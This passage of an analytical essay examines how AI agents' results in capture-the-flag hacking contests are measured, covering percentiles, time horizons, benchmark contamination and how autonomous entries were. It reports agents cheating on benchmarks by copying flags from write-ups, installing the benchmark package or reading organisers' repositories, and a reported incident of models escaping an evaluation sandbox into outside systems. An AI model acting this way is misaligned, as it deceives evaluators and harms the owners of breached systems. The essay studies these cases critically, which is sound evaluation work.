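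Even the researchers reporting these percentiles lose track of how many teams they are counting. In their later paper, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues give 97.8% as the lowest of CAI's five peak percentiles. But in their own table, CAI peaked at 6th of 163 teams in AI vs. Humans, which is about 96%. The claim holds only if the field was 403 teams, which would put 6th place above 98%.

Switching to active teams removes the idle accounts, but it leaves in everyone who solved one very easy challenge and went to bed. "Competent" in premise 1 ought to mean more than that. The ranks allow a rough test, in which the bar for the comparison group rises step by step:

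| Comparison group | Share CAI beat, AI vs. Humans | Share CAI beat, Cyber Apocalypse |
|---|---|---|
| All registered teams | 95% | 89% |
| Active teams | 88% | 79% |
| Upper half of active teams | 76% | 57% |
| Upper quarter of active teams | 51% | 14% |
| Upper tenth of active teams | 0% | 0% |

If the upper half of active teams are the competent ones, CAI beat most of them in both contests, and premise 1 holds. If only the upper quarter are competent, CAI was average among them in the first contest and near the bottom in the second. The comparison is biased against CAI in one respect, because the table groups human teams by their results in the same contest, which partly reflect luck. The Cyber Apocalypse column also reflects the three-hour limit. Still, the "top 5%" finish alone doesn't show that the share of teams CAI beat falls from 95% to 0% as the comparison group narrows.

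### Solve rates and known opponents

The share of human teams that solved each challenge is more informative than a rank. Anthropic reports that no AI entry in AI vs. Humans solved one of the challenges, and that about 14% of participating human teams did, the lowest human solve rate on the board. So at least one agent solved every challenge that more than about 14% of active human teams solved. This comparison shows how hard the challenges were for people, and it doesn't change when more inactive accounts sign up.

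The share of teams that solve a challenge counts a team that never opened it the same as a team that spent a day on it and failed. Hack The Box could fix this by dividing the number of solvers by the number of teams that opened the challenge, since its system records when a participant first downloads a challenge's files or starts its server. Teams choose what to open, so this rate would be too high on challenges that only specialists attempt, but the direction of the error would be known.

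Another option is to rank the AI entry within a group of people whose experience is known, such as teams that already had a world ranking. The group has to be chosen before the contest, because picking experts by their results guarantees that they did well. This would have worked poorly in AI vs. Humans, since few ranked teams showed interest. Even if more had entered, saturation would have left the strong teams bunched at 19 or 20 solves.

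### The one-hour time horizon

Petrov and Volkov used the Cyber Apocalypse results to estimate the 50% time horizon, a measure that doesn't use ranks. It is the time people need for tasks that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, developed the method for software tasks, where it had found a horizon of about an hour.

The estimate starts with a human time for each challenge, the median solving time that Hack The Box also uses to rate difficulty. Each challenge then gets a mark for whether AI solved it. If AI tends to solve the quick ones and fail the slow ones, a falling curve fits the results, such as

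p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k),

where p is the chance that AI solves a challenge, t is the human time, k sets how steeply the chance falls, and h is the horizon. When t equals h, p is one half. For instance, with h at 78 minutes and an invented k of 1, the AI would solve 86% of challenges that take people 13 minutes and 14% of those that take them eight hours.

The curve needs failures as well as successes to show where the success rate falls to one half. In AI vs. Humans, the agents failed only one of 20 challenges, which gave almost no evidence of where that point lies. Cyber Apocalypse had plenty of failures, and the point came out at 1.3 hours, according to a reading of Palisade's chart in The Decoder's *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions*.

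That chart uses the solving times of the top 1% of human teams, but Petrov and Volkov describe the result as challenges that take about an hour for "a median CTF participant". If ordinary participants took three times as long as the best teams on every challenge, the horizon in ordinary participants' time would also be three times as long, or nearly four hours, with no change in the AI, because p depends only on t/h. "The top 1%" is also ambiguous, since it means about 40 teams if only active teams are counted and about 80 if all registered teams are.

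Petrov and Volkov checked how much the choice of experts matters by recalculating the horizon with larger and smaller groups of top teams. They found that the estimates kept "a similar order of magnitude", which is a loose standard because estimates of half an hour and three hours would both meet it.

Survivorship bias probably makes the estimates look steadier than they should, because only people who solve a challenge have a solving time. Nearly everyone finishes an easy challenge, so its median time is that of an ordinary player. Ordinary players give up on hard challenges, so the median there comes from the few strong players who remain. Hard challenges therefore look quicker than they would be for an ordinary player, which lowers the estimated horizon when the whole field is the reference group.

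The clock measures elapsed time rather than effort, and it keeps running while a player sleeps or works on something else. The resulting times can mislead badly. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues compared CAI's practice runs on Hack The Box with the first person ever to solve each challenge. The human record was ten seconds for a very easy forensics challenge and nearly five days for a very easy reverse-engineering challenge, though presumably nobody worked on the second for five days. CAI solved it in 19 seconds, which they count as 21,975 times faster than a human. Hack The Box's contest figures are better, since the clock starts when a participant opens the challenge and the median is less erratic than a record. *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, a separate attempt to calculate cyber horizons, uses first-solve times for the challenges it takes from the Cybench collection,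 so its human baseline for those challenges is the single fastest team in the world.

On the AI side, the main distortion comes from the short playing time. CAI accounts for most of the successes, and it stopped after three hours. Some of its failures must be challenges it had never reached or had only just begun, but they count the same as challenges it could not do. Palisade's other agents could not make up for this because they had no way to attempt most of the board. The method Petrov and Volkov describe does not adjust for the early stop, so the 78 minutes, which measures how long very good human teams take, is better read as a lower bound on what CAI could do in March 2025. The figure is also for a 50% success rate, which makes the abstract's word "reliably" too strong.

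Evaluators who pay and time their own experts have some of the same problems. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) chose its experts and set its own token limit, but it warned alongside its 2026 cyber time horizons that other experts could be faster or slower, that it had only a few human times for its six longest tasks, each of eight hours or more, and that the token limit was low enough to hold recent models back.

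### Whether beating an open field means much

Sceptical readers responded to reports such as The Decoder's "AI agents outperform human teams" by pointing out that the agents had outperformed only some of the human teams, and that many entrants in an open contest are not trying very hard. The results support both points. No agent beat any of the 19 human teams that solved everything, and most of the registered teams in AI vs. Humans never scored.

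Petrov and Volkov defend head-to-head results as easier to interpret, and more useful for policy, than benchmark scores. They have a point, because an official who hears that a model scored 32% on a set of 62 hacking puzzles learns almost nothing when the score depends on who wrote the puzzles. If thousands of people attempted the same set, we at least know how hard the puzzles are. Open contests also produce far more human data than any evaluator could afford to buy, and Palisade published its data for AI vs. Humans so that others can choose their own denominator for the percentile.

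Some of the opposition was serious. The fastest human teams kept pace with the agents, and when Petrov and Volkov asked how, the players credited long experience with standard techniques. One had been "playing on a couple of internationally-ranked teams". This is the best evidence for premise 1 in either contest, and it doesn't depend on the percentile. On easy to medium cryptography and reverse engineering, the best agents of March 2025 were about as fast as experienced players and solved one challenge fewer. The comparison rests on perhaps 20 teams. The other 380 or so made the headline percentage smaller but added very little information about the agents.

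Even a weak result against the middle of the field still matters to an official worried about attackers. If an agent can do what a keen amateur can do, people without an amateur's training can use it to do the same. That argument relies only on the middle rows of the table above, and it holds despite the sceptics' objection. The inference to hidden capability needs more evidence, because it uses the human field to compare a contest result with a system card, and that comparison is unreliable when the field changes with who signs up.

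The field and the challenges behind a rank have also changed since 2025. Help Net Security reports that 15 teams solved every challenge in Hack The Box's 2026 benchmark for company teams, up from three in 2025 and two in 2024. The organisers also changed the set of challenges, so AI may not explain the whole rise, but the best teams had already built AI into how they work. Debono writes that AI now solves most jeopardy challenges in a single attempt, and that a model released the day before a contest can do so with a puzzle that took months to write. The RAND report *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) concludes that AI capabilities now exceed what the simpler test settings can measure, and calls for tests against active defenders. The results of such tests would depend on how good the defenders are.

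## Why challenges written for a live contest resist contamination

A high rank means little if the agent had already read the solutions. Premise 2 is that it hadn't, because the challenges were new. Contamination means that a test's tasks or solutions are in a model's training data, or that the model can access them during the test. Live contests avoid the worst contamination, but nobody can repeat their results, and a new challenge can differ from old ones only in minor ways.

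### How a fixed benchmark leaks

Like InterCode-CTF, the other well-known CTF benchmarks reuse old challenges. According to *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025), NYU CTF Bench draws on the CSAW student contests of 2017 to 2023, and Cybench on four professional contests of 2022 to 2024. Solutions get into training data mainly through write-ups, the step-by-step accounts that players publish after a contest, often with the flag included. Models are also sometimes trained on challenges deliberately. The same paper describes fine-tuning models on 486 records of agents solving 274 challenges, which makes those challenges useless for testing those models.

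Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Reveree*, tested whether models had memorised flags by giving them only each challenge's description, with no files or tools. Claude Opus 4.7 produced the complete flag for 7.4% of the picoCTF challenges, probably two out of 27, judging by the percentages. For 25.9%, its answer shared at least four consecutive characters with the real flag, though a match that short could come from guessing a single word. No model produced a complete flag for the NYU challenges.

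They also renamed or paraphrased challenges that a model had already solved and ran it again. The solve rate fell by at most 5 points on picoCTF but by 7.7 to 30 points on the NYU challenges, where the first test had found almost no memorisation. Luck may explain this. The solve rate started at 100% because they kept only the challenges that the model had solved on its single try. An agent that solves a hard challenge half the time would fail about half of the reruns even if the challenge were unchanged, and they did not rerun the unchanged challenges for comparison.

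Agents can also find solutions during the test. Lee, Bae and Yun (2026), in *CTFusion*, added web search to an existing agent, D-CIPHER, and ran it on 180 NYU challenges with three models. Its solve rate rose from 12.59% to 24.07%, or about 62 more solves. They found 71 cases of cheating in the logs, enough to explain the whole gain. The agent copied the flag from a public source in 63 cases and used a write-up in the other 8. For one challenge, it installed the benchmark's Python package, which contains every flag, and printed the one it needed.

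Agents remembering or looking up answers may be a minor problem compared with badly built challenges. In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) traced 1,056 flags that six models recovered on four public benchmarks. They found an executed attack behind 72.9% of the flags and a sound derivation without an executed attack behind another 10.9%. The other 16.2% had neither. The challenge exposed its flag directly in 151 cases, and the agent remembered or looked up the answer in only 17. In one run, Claude Opus 4.8 could not reach the target of a web challenge, so it opened the organisers' public repository and read the flag in their write-up. A live contest would prevent the 17 cases of recall or lookup but not necessarily the 151 exposed flags, since a new challenge can also expose its flag, to human players as well as agents.

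### What a live contest changes

Organisers normally keep challenges secret until the start, so no model has trained on them and no web page explains them.

The deadline also limits contamination through repeated tuning. Someone who runs a fixed benchmark many times can keep adjusting the harness until the score rises, without any flag entering the training data. A weekend contest leaves little time for that, but longer contests leave more. During the ten-day PicoCTF, an Anthropic researcher spent part of the time pasting challenges into a chat window. Claude progressed much faster when it had access to Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with hacking tools. The 64-day Pointer Overflow contest, which CAI entered, would have allowed far more tuning.

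A live contest also gives a cleaner measure of difficulty because everyone starts without the solution, whereas some people who attempt an old challenge may have read it.

Benchmark designers can make a fixed benchmark fresher, for instance by using only vulnerabilities published after a model's training cut-off. *Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security* (2025) points out two problems with this. Attackers sometimes exploit a flaw before anyone publishes it, so a model may already know about a flaw published after its cut-off. The rule also excludes older techniques, which still matter because company networks run old software. A contest organiser can avoid the second problem by writing a new challenge about an old technique.

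Secrecy doesn't prevent every kind of contamination, though. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) sorts leaks by what the model has learned about: the test item itself, the source its author worked from, a later event that settled the answer, or the general pattern the item follows. Answers found during the run are a separate type. Holding a test back prevents only leaks of the item itself. A secret CTF challenge based on a published vulnerability still has its source material in the training data, and a newly written challenge can follow a template that the model has seen hundreds of times.

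### The same agents on old and new challenges

Lee and colleagues compared old and new challenges most directly. They entered two agents, EnIGMA and D-CIPHER, in five online contests in 2025 and ran them on 180 challenges from NYU CTF Bench. Each agent had three attempts per challenge, at about $3 each. All the agents shared one team account, and software between them and the contest server kept each agent from learning what the others had solved.

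| Agent and model | NYU CTF Bench | Five live contests |
|---|---|---|
| EnIGMA, GPT-4.1 | 19.44% | 9.66% |
| D-CIPHER, GPT-4.1 | 14.44% | 5.11% |
| EnIGMA, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.22% | 5.11% |
| D-CIPHER, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.56% | 5.11% |
| EnIGMA, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.22% | 6.82% |
| D-CIPHER, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.78% | 5.68% |

The averages are 14.4% on the old challenges and 6.3% on the new ones. These models are well behind those of 2026, so the ratio between the averages is more interesting than the averages themselves.

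The gap may reflect differences in difficulty as well as contamination. Lee and colleagues argue that the two sets are roughly equally hard because CTFtime gives the contests similar weights, but they admit that weight is a coarse measure of difficulty. To separate the two effects, they told D-CIPHER not to use any pre-trained knowledge about the task. With GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, its average on the old challenges fell from 13.6% to 9.7%. D-CIPHER averaged 5.4% with the same two models in the live contests, so the instruction closed a little under half of the gap. This is a shaky estimate of contamination, because the instruction may also have discouraged the models from using ordinary security knowledge, and a model may not be able to ignore what it has memorised.

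Contamination in old benchmarks usually makes hidden capability look smaller than it is. If a developer tests a model on public challenges, recalled solutions raise the developer's score and narrow the gap between it and a contest score on fresh challenges.

### Three kinds of novelty

An unseen challenge may differ from earlier ones only in its flag, combine known techniques in a new way, or require a new technique.

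Organisers could give the XOR challenge described earlier a new flag by replacing the key "maple" with another word and encrypting a different message. A model that had memorised only the old flag would fail, but one that remembered the write-up would solve the challenge immediately. *Capture the Flags* (2026) automates more thorough changes, using software that rewrites a challenge's source code into a family of variants with the same underlying exploit.

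One challenge in the live contest run by Tang and colleagues combined known techniques in a new way. The player had a program with a graphical window that revealed the flag when given the correct password. Solving it meant reading the compiled code, using a standard list of leaked passwords, and reproducing thousands of calls to a random number generator. Each step is familiar to experienced players, but they still had to work out that this program needed all of them.

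A technique stops being new once someone publishes it. Wiener's attack recovers an RSA private key when part of that key is too small. A challenge built on that weakness would have required players to invent the attack before Michael Wiener published it in 1990, but now they only need to recognise when it applies. Macaulay, Bouabid and colleagues (2026), in *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions*, list Wiener's attack among those that agents now carry out from start to finish. They observe the same process happening faster in web challenges, where a challenge with no published precursor resists AI until someone publishes a write-up.

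Only a challenge that requires a new technique tests more than transfer from old write-ups. If only the flag is new, the old solution works unchanged. If the challenge combines known techniques in a new way, each step has a write-up, but the agent still has to recognise which steps apply, put them in order and fix what breaks. Human players learn this skill from the same write-ups, so premise 2 holds for new combinations if "skill" means applying known methods to an unfamiliar target, which is all that many attackers need to do. But a high score on such challenges is not evidence that a model can discover a method that nobody has described.

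Nobody seems to have counted how many contest challenges fall into each category. Tang and colleagues write that players can rarely reuse the exact solution to one challenge in a later contest, which would make challenges with only a new flag uncommon, but they give no figures. Macaulay and colleagues report that easy and medium cryptography challenges revolve around well-known exploits. New combinations therefore probably make up most of an ordinary contest, including AI vs. Humans, where the highest listed difficulty was medium.

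Counting the challenges that AI fails to solve wouldn't show how many require new techniques. At Insomni'hack, one of the contests that Macaulay and colleagues followed in the 2025–26 season, the top team used AI to solve 27 of 30 challenges. Of the other three, one was about eight gigabytes, so the organisers had to hand it out physically, one was a video game on a real console, and one required players to manipulate the organisers in person. These were awkward for software, but nothing in their descriptions suggests a new hacking technique. Macaulay and colleagues also argue that models cannot invent new mathematics, because models still failed advanced cryptography challenges. This is weak evidence about later models, since it comes largely from one season of competitive play, and players reported a jump in AI performance midway through it.

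### A live contest with agents on the same challenges

William & Mary and IBM Research collaborated on the on-site study by Tang and colleagues, so accounts from either institution describe the same event.

The contest ran for 24 hours on campus. All 17 challenges were written for the event. Nine were easy and worth 300 points each, six were medium and worth 500, and two were hard and worth 1,000, for a total of 7,700. Most were as hard as CSAW's or slightly harder, and two or three were close to DEF CON level.

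Ninety-five people played, apparently in 43 teams, judging by the solve rates. Forty-one players joined the study, of whom 34 were undergraduates, 17 had never played a CTF and only 5 had played more than four. They could use CTFriend, a chat assistant that ran Claude models, and 38 did. The agents' human opponents were therefore mostly inexperienced, and many had help from the same models.

Participants often used that help poorly. Before the contest, 80% of them expected to work with the assistant by trial and error, but during it, participants most often pasted in the whole challenge and asked for a solution. They typically sent back the output of a suggested command within 23 seconds and rejected fewer than 1% of suggestions after looking at them. Participants with more AI experience succeeded in 62% of the tasks whose outcome was clear, compared with 27% for those with less.

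The researchers tested four agents, each with three Claude models. Claude Code is a general coding assistant, while the NYU and Cybench agents come from CTF research. The fourth was a proprietary security agent whose developers had finished near the top of NeuroGrid's AI field. Each agent had up to three attempts per challenge, with a larger budget each time, such as $3, $5 and $10 for Sonnet 4.5. The table shows the challenges solved and the points they are worth.

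| Agent | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.1 | Haiku 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary | 12 (4,900) | 10 (4,300) | 3 (1,100) |
| Claude Code | 11 (4,600) | 8 (3,500) | 3 (1,100) |
| NYU | 7 (3,000) | 4 (1,400) | 3 (1,100) |
| Cybench | 3 (900) | 2 (600) | 1 (300) |

The proprietary agent with Sonnet 4.5 would have finished second among the human teams, and Claude Code with the same model would have tied for third. Tang and colleagues say the proprietary agent cost about $95 and took roughly four hours. However, their average times per challenge add up to nearly 15 hours, so the four-hour figure probably leaves out much of the time the agent spent on failures.

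The best agent solved every challenge that at least two human teams solved. Of the five challenges it failed, two were each solved by only one human team and three by no team. Because the human field had so few experts, these results are strong evidence that the agent beat good students but little evidence of how it would do against professionals.

Tang and colleagues also conclude that agents are stronger at cryptography and forensics and people at reverse engineering. But they report each category's gap as a sum over its challenges. The human lead in reverse engineering averages about 3.5 points per challenge across three challenges, which is far too little to support a general claim. The figures also average all 12 combinations of agent and model, including the weakest, while the best combinations solved two of the three reverse engineering challenges.

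Some agents failed because they got stuck in loops, rewriting the same wrong solution or starting over. Others lacked a tool they needed. The NYU agent's network tool, for example, couldn't hold an interactive web session. On a challenge involving an unfamiliar device's firmware, the three agents whose logs the researchers studied identified the architecture but didn't know enough to continue, although the NYU agent got further by trying other tools.

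The proprietary agent failed the graphical password challenge because its environment had no display, and it spent its budget trying to fix that. Its developers then retried all five failed challenges with occasional human help. On the password challenge, a person told the agent to read the program's code instead of running it, supplied the password list that a firewall had blocked, and suggested looking at more of the code. The agent and its helper solved two more challenges and reached 5,700 points, which would have won the contest. The result shows that a few hints can help a lot, but it isn't a fair first place, because this was an extra attempt and the developers already knew where the agent had failed.

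The comparison between agents has similar weaknesses. The proprietary agent's developers ran it on a server with 64 processor cores and 756 GB of memory, while Claude Code ran in a virtual machine with 8 cores and 7.4 GB. The researchers tried six prompts for Claude Code and reported the best. The comparison covered only one event with 17 challenges, so one or two lucky solves could change the ranking.

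### How freshness can still fail

An organiser who is short of time may adapt an old challenge, changing the flag but leaving a solution that a published write-up already explains. Human players who remember the original benefit too, but a model trained on most of the published write-ups benefits more. Entrants could check for reuse by searching for each challenge after the contest.

Teams can also pass solutions to each other during the event, and a contest that lasts several weeks gives them more time to do so. If each team has its own flag, the organisers can catch a copied flag but not a copied method.

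Web access matters less when no write-up exists, but an agent can still look up the vulnerability behind a challenge. An agent could also attack the test. Angulo and colleagues describe an incident in July 2026 in which models escaped the sandbox of a cyber evaluation and broke into outside systems. Accounts disagree on whether the models reached the answers that way. A contest server would be a similar target, and keeping the challenges off the web would not protect them from a break-in.

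Organisers may also use AI to draft challenges. A model presumably tends to write challenges that resemble those in its training data, and a related model could find them unusually easy. This effect would favour AI teams over human ones even if no challenge had leaked, but nobody appears to have measured it.

### What freshness costs

Each entrant gets one run at a live contest. *STRIATUM-CTF* (2026) describes an AI system that won a four-hour student contest at Florida State University in November 2025, with 215 points to the best human team's 205. Its developers rightly treat this narrow win as evidence of feasibility, not of statistical superiority over people. The hypothetical agent described earlier, with a 60% chance of solving each of 20 challenges, would solve between 8 and 16 of them in about 96% of contests. Lee and colleagues could not run their agents often enough during the live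 contests to calculate reliable confidence intervals.

Entrants also cannot choose how hard the challenges are. Claude solved 32 of 41 challenges at PicoCTF and none at PlaidCTF a few weeks later, and these results provide little information about how it performs on challenges of intermediate difficulty.

The contest also can no longer serve as a secret test once it ends, because players publish their solutions. Commissioning private challenges only delays their exposure. According to *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), the security company XBOW paid outside firms to write original challenges and kept them confidential until it released the set. DARPA took on a similar expense when it planted its own flaws in software for its contest.

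Tracking progress with fresh challenges therefore requires a new set for each new model, and a higher score might just mean that the new set was easier. Running the older models on the new set too solves this problem. Tang and colleagues tested three models on the same 17 challenges, so difficulty can't explain why the proprietary agent solved 12 with Sonnet 4.5 and 3 with Haiku 3.5.

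## What counts as an AI team and what counts as a human one

New challenges stop an agent from recalling most answers, but the person running it can still supply them. Comparing AI teams with human teams assumes that the AI system, rather than the people around it, earned its score, and that the human teams earned theirs without AI. By 2026, neither assumption was safe in an open contest.

### A scale of autonomy

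Entrants and organisers use words like "autonomous" and "human-in-the-loop" loosely, and sometimes apply both to the same entry. The scale below sorts entries by what people do after the contest starts.

| Level | What people do during the contest | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|
| Chat use | Choose the approach, run the commands, paste the results back | Explains, suggests, writes code |
| Steered agent | Watch the agent and give it hints, files or a new direction | Runs commands and decides most steps |
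| Supervised agent | Start it, restart it, tell it to keep going | Decides every step towards the flag |
| Unattended agent | Nothing | Also fetches new challenges and submits flags |

Nobody steers the AI at the supervised and unattended levels, so entries at both levels count as autonomous. Supervision can be hard to tell from steering, but one workable test is whether a script that knew nothing about the challenge could have done what the person did. A script could restart a crashed agent, type "continue" every ten minutes, or tell an agent that had given up to try something else. Restarting an agent by hand gives it one more attempt, which affects the budget, but the AI still gets credit for the solution. A script could not notice that an agent keeps trying to run a program it should be reading. In the campus study by Tang and colleagues, a person gave the proprietary agent that hint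 when it retried its failed challenges, and the hint was part of the solution.

Some interventions fall in between. A person who decides which challenge to use the expensive model on, or which of two candidate flags looks more plausible, is using a little knowledge of hacking and probably won't write it down.

People can also put their knowledge into the harness beforehand. Xi and colleagues describe an entry to the expert track of the CSAW student contest whose prompts set out, for each category, the steps an experienced player would take. The entry used separate agents to decompile programs, debug them and criticise scripts. Premise 3 can still hold for an entry like this, because the track required full autonomy and the premise concerns the whole system. But the score is a poor guide to what the model could do without those prompts.

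### Where real entries fall

| Entry | Result | Level | Record of what people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 student teams at CSAW, 2025 | Average of 2.7 solves out of 16 | Mostly chat use | Conversation logs, which the organisers required |
| A security consultant at BSidesSF 2026 | Solved almost everything | Steered agent | The player's own account |
| CAI at NeuroGrid, 2025 | 1st among AI teams | Steered or supervised | No count of interventions |
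| 0ca at NeuroGrid, 2025 | 5th among AI teams | Supervised, with some steering | Published records of all attempts |
| *STRIATUM-CTF* at Florida State, 2025 | 1st of 22 scoring teams | Probably supervised | The set-up, but no log of the contest |
| Top ten teams at BSidesSF 2026 | Solved everything | Unattended for most challenges | Another player's account; the winners published their code |

CAI is the hardest to classify. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues call it autonomous throughout their paper and describe its design as "minimal-intervention", but they also write that it gets through contests in an automated manner "with humans teleoperating". Teleoperating normally means driving a machine from a distance, which would make CAI a steered agent. They don't report how often anyone intervened or what that person typed, either at NeuroGrid or in the March 2025 contests that gave CAI its best-known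 ranks. A log of the interventions could have shown whether people steered the agent or only restarted it.

0ca captured 38 of NeuroGrid's 45 flags. Restarting and encouraging the agents passes the script test, but 0ca also worked through some challenges interactively with a model, which fails it. Anyone can check the published records to see which solves were interactive.

STRIATUM-CTF's win in the student contest at Florida State University on 15 November 2025 is the clearest case of an AI entry finishing first against human competitors. More than 30 teams registered, and 22 solved at least one challenge. Most of the entrants had taken the university's course on offensive security, and most of the challenges involved binary exploitation or web security. The system ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 with off-the-shelf tools and solved 26 challenges, two more than the second-place team. It scored 215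 points, against 205 for the second team and 200 for the third, and no other team reached 135. It solved its last challenge in minute 233 of 240. An average solve was worth about eight points, so it won by little more than one challenge.

The developers list the model, the tools and the documentation they gave the system, but they don't record what the operator typed during those four hours. In a later test of 180 runs on 15 older challenges, the operator interrupted about every ten minutes to type "Continue" and gave no hints. If the operator did the same at the contest, the win counts as the AI's. However, an operator who is ten points ahead with seven minutes left has a reason to help that an experimenter lacks. The developers used the same desktop application at the contest and in the tests, where it did not store the agent's individual tool calls.

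The developers also write that every other team was human, but they don't describe checking whether those teams used AI, and some may have. In Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026), an employee of the consultancy recalls looking around the room at the 2025 BSidesSF contest in San Francisco and seeing ChatGPT open on almost half the players' screens.

### Reading the logs at CSAW

The organisers of CSAW's contest for AI-assisted solving gave every team the correct flags for the 16 challenges in the 2025 standard track so that teams could check their answers. A correct flag therefore did not prove that a team had solved a challenge, so Xi and colleagues gave credit only where the conversation logs or agent records showed how the team had solved it.

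Eight submissions were thrown out in 2024 and 2025. The log of one recorded a model correctly breaking an RSA encryption challenge by finding a prime factor that two keys shared, but the final script printed a flag that someone had typed into it instead of computing the flag from the recovered key. In another, a team claimed that its agent had solved the challenge autonomously, but a person had told the agent which two weaknesses to combine and how to exploit one of them. An ordinary scoreboard would have accepted both flags because they were correct.

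Seventy-five teams registered for the standard track, 38 took part and 22 produced a valid solve. The 17 teams that worked with a model step by step solved an average of 2.7 challenges, compared with 5.5 for the two that used autonomous agents and 7.7 for the three that mixed the methods. The last two groups are too small to show much about the effect of autonomy, and Xi and colleagues point out that teams that can build an agent also tend to know more about security.

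The logs are more informative about teams led by a person. Xi and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to label 48 of these teams' conversations and found that the AI led the problem-solving in 29. In those 29, the person typically asked for a solution and stopped after fewer than two exchanges. Two reviewers checked 15 of the labels and agreed with 12. A person's involvement is therefore weak evidence that they earned the score. Premise 3 can fail because people helped the AI, but the label "human-in-the-loop" can also be applied to solves that the AI did almost alone.

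### NeuroGrid, November 2025

NeuroGrid is the largest comparison between teams with AI and teams without. Hack The Box ran it as two events with the same 36 challenges, across nine domains and four levels of difficulty. Entrants to the AI event connected their agents to the platform through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of linking models to outside tools. 0ca says agents competed autonomously in that event, but Hack The Box's *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report*, published in March 2026, describes the same entrants as AI teams with human oversight. The report compares people using agents with people who were supposed to have none, and it has no separate results for unattended agents.

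#### The solve rates

The report counts 958 human teams and 120 AI teams that attempted at least one challenge. Petrov and Volkov counted a team as active only if it solved at least one. By that stricter standard, there were 441 human teams (46% of those that tried) and 87 AI teams (72.5%, which Hack The Box gives as 73.3%).

AI teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the human rate. The advantage shrank among stronger teams, while the speed advantage grew:

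| Group | Approximate size, AI and human | AI solve rate ÷ human solve rate | AI speed ÷ human speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All teams that attempted a challenge | 120 and 958 | 3.2 | 1.4 (solvers only) |
| Top 25% | 30 and 240 | 2.84 | Not given |
| Top 10% | 12 and 96 | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| Top 5% | 6 and 48 | 1.69 | 4.1 |

The group sizes are based on the assumption that Hack The Box calculated its percentages out of the teams that made at least one attempt. If so, the bottom row describes about six AI teams. The speeds are based on median times among the teams that solved each challenge. Help Net Security reports that AI teams were slightly slower on average across all solving teams, but this contradicts Hack The Box's own figure, which is preferable.

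The 3.2 figure depends partly on how Hack The Box calculated it. For each of the 36 challenges, it divided the AI solve rate by the human rate, and it then averaged the ratios, which gives a lot of weight to challenges that few people solved. For example, if 60% of AI teams and 40% of human teams solve one challenge, and 10% and 1% solve another, the ratios are 1.5 and 10, which average 5.75. But the AI teams' solve rate across both challenges is only 1.7 times the human teams' rate.

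The ratio also depends on which teams are counted. Among teams that solved at least one challenge, the solve rates were 27% and 16%, a ratio of 1.7. If these are average shares of the 36 challenges, including the teams that tried but solved nothing lowers them to about 20% and 7%, a ratio of 2.7. The remaining gap between 2.7 and 3.2 presumably comes from averaging ratios.

Hack The Box calls NeuroGrid the largest controlled comparison of its kind. The company controlled the challenges, but teams chose which event to enter. Someone who enters an AI-only contest with a working agent has probably prepared more than someone who signs up for a free weekend contest. Some of the AI teams' advantage among all teams must therefore reflect who entered, though nobody can say how much.

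The ratio of AI to human solves falls among the top teams partly because the same lead gives a smaller ratio when both teams solve more challenges. An AI team that solves 6 challenges to a human team's 3 has a ratio of 2, while one that solves 23 to 20 has a ratio of 1.15. The ratio still favours AI among the top 5%, so good human teams solved fewer challenges than good teams with agents.

#### Difficulty and domain

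On average, 42.6% of AI teams and 19.1% of human teams solved a challenge rated very easy. For easy challenges, the rates were 20.1% and 5.9%. The relative gap was largest on medium challenges, where the AI success rate was 3.89 times the human rate, compared with 2.97 times on hard ones. Three of the 36 challenges were not solved by any AI team.

By domain, the advantage ranged from a ratio of 5.15 in secure coding to 1.68 in forensics. Hack The Box writes that elite teams came close to parity in coding and reverse engineering, and credits human creativity. The ratios for those domains, 2.09 and 2.17, presumably cover all teams, since a ratio of 2 isn't close to parity. Creativity doesn't explain why the gap was smallest in forensics, which the report doesn't list as a creative domain.

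#### 36 challenges against 32, and 41 flags out of 45

In November 2025, the best human team solved all 36 challenges and the best AI team solved 32. The human winner came from a field of 958 teams and the AI winner from a field of 120, so the human winner would probably be stronger even if the two fields were equally good on average.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report that CAI won the AI event with 41 of 45 flags, a 91% solve rate. Hack The Box counts 32 of 36 challenges, or 89%. The two results are consistent because some challenges held more than one flag. The four flags CAI missed could leave between one and four challenges unfinished, and Hack The Box's figure fits if each missing flag came from a different challenge. Three of the missing flags would then belong to the challenges that no AI team solved.

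The accounts of the prize are harder to reconcile. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues write that CAI claimed a top prize of $50,000, while 0ca describes $50,000 in AI credits shared by the top three teams. 0ca competed in the event and was describing its terms, so the $50,000 may be the whole prize pool.

In their paper on CAI, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also conclude that it was 20 times faster than people, which NeuroGrid cannot support. Their results section says that CAI reached 10,517 points in 64 minutes and that 0ca took more than 24 hours to do the same. Their discussion then attributes the 24 hours to "human teams". But 0ca's entry was an AI agent, and no human team was on that scoreboard. Even the comparison with 0ca is doubtful, because they report elsewhere that 0ca scored 834 points an hour for the first 12 hours, enough to reach about 10,000 points in half the stated time.

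Some readers have also seen the 36-to-32 result with the wrong date. *Top security teams use AI agents, says Hack The Box* (Woollacott, 2026) moves from the results of the 2026 Global Cyber Skills Benchmark, Hack The Box's contest for company teams, to NeuroGrid's 3.2, 1.69 and 36-to-32 figures without mentioning NeuroGrid. The article therefore reads as if the best human team had beaten the best AI team in 2026. The 2026 benchmark did not have separate human and AI fields and produced no such result. Hack The Box's own brief on the contest, *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team*, repeats the NeuroGrid figures next to the 2026 ones but labels them correctly, and Help Net Security also kept the two sets separate.

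### How the human comparison group disappeared

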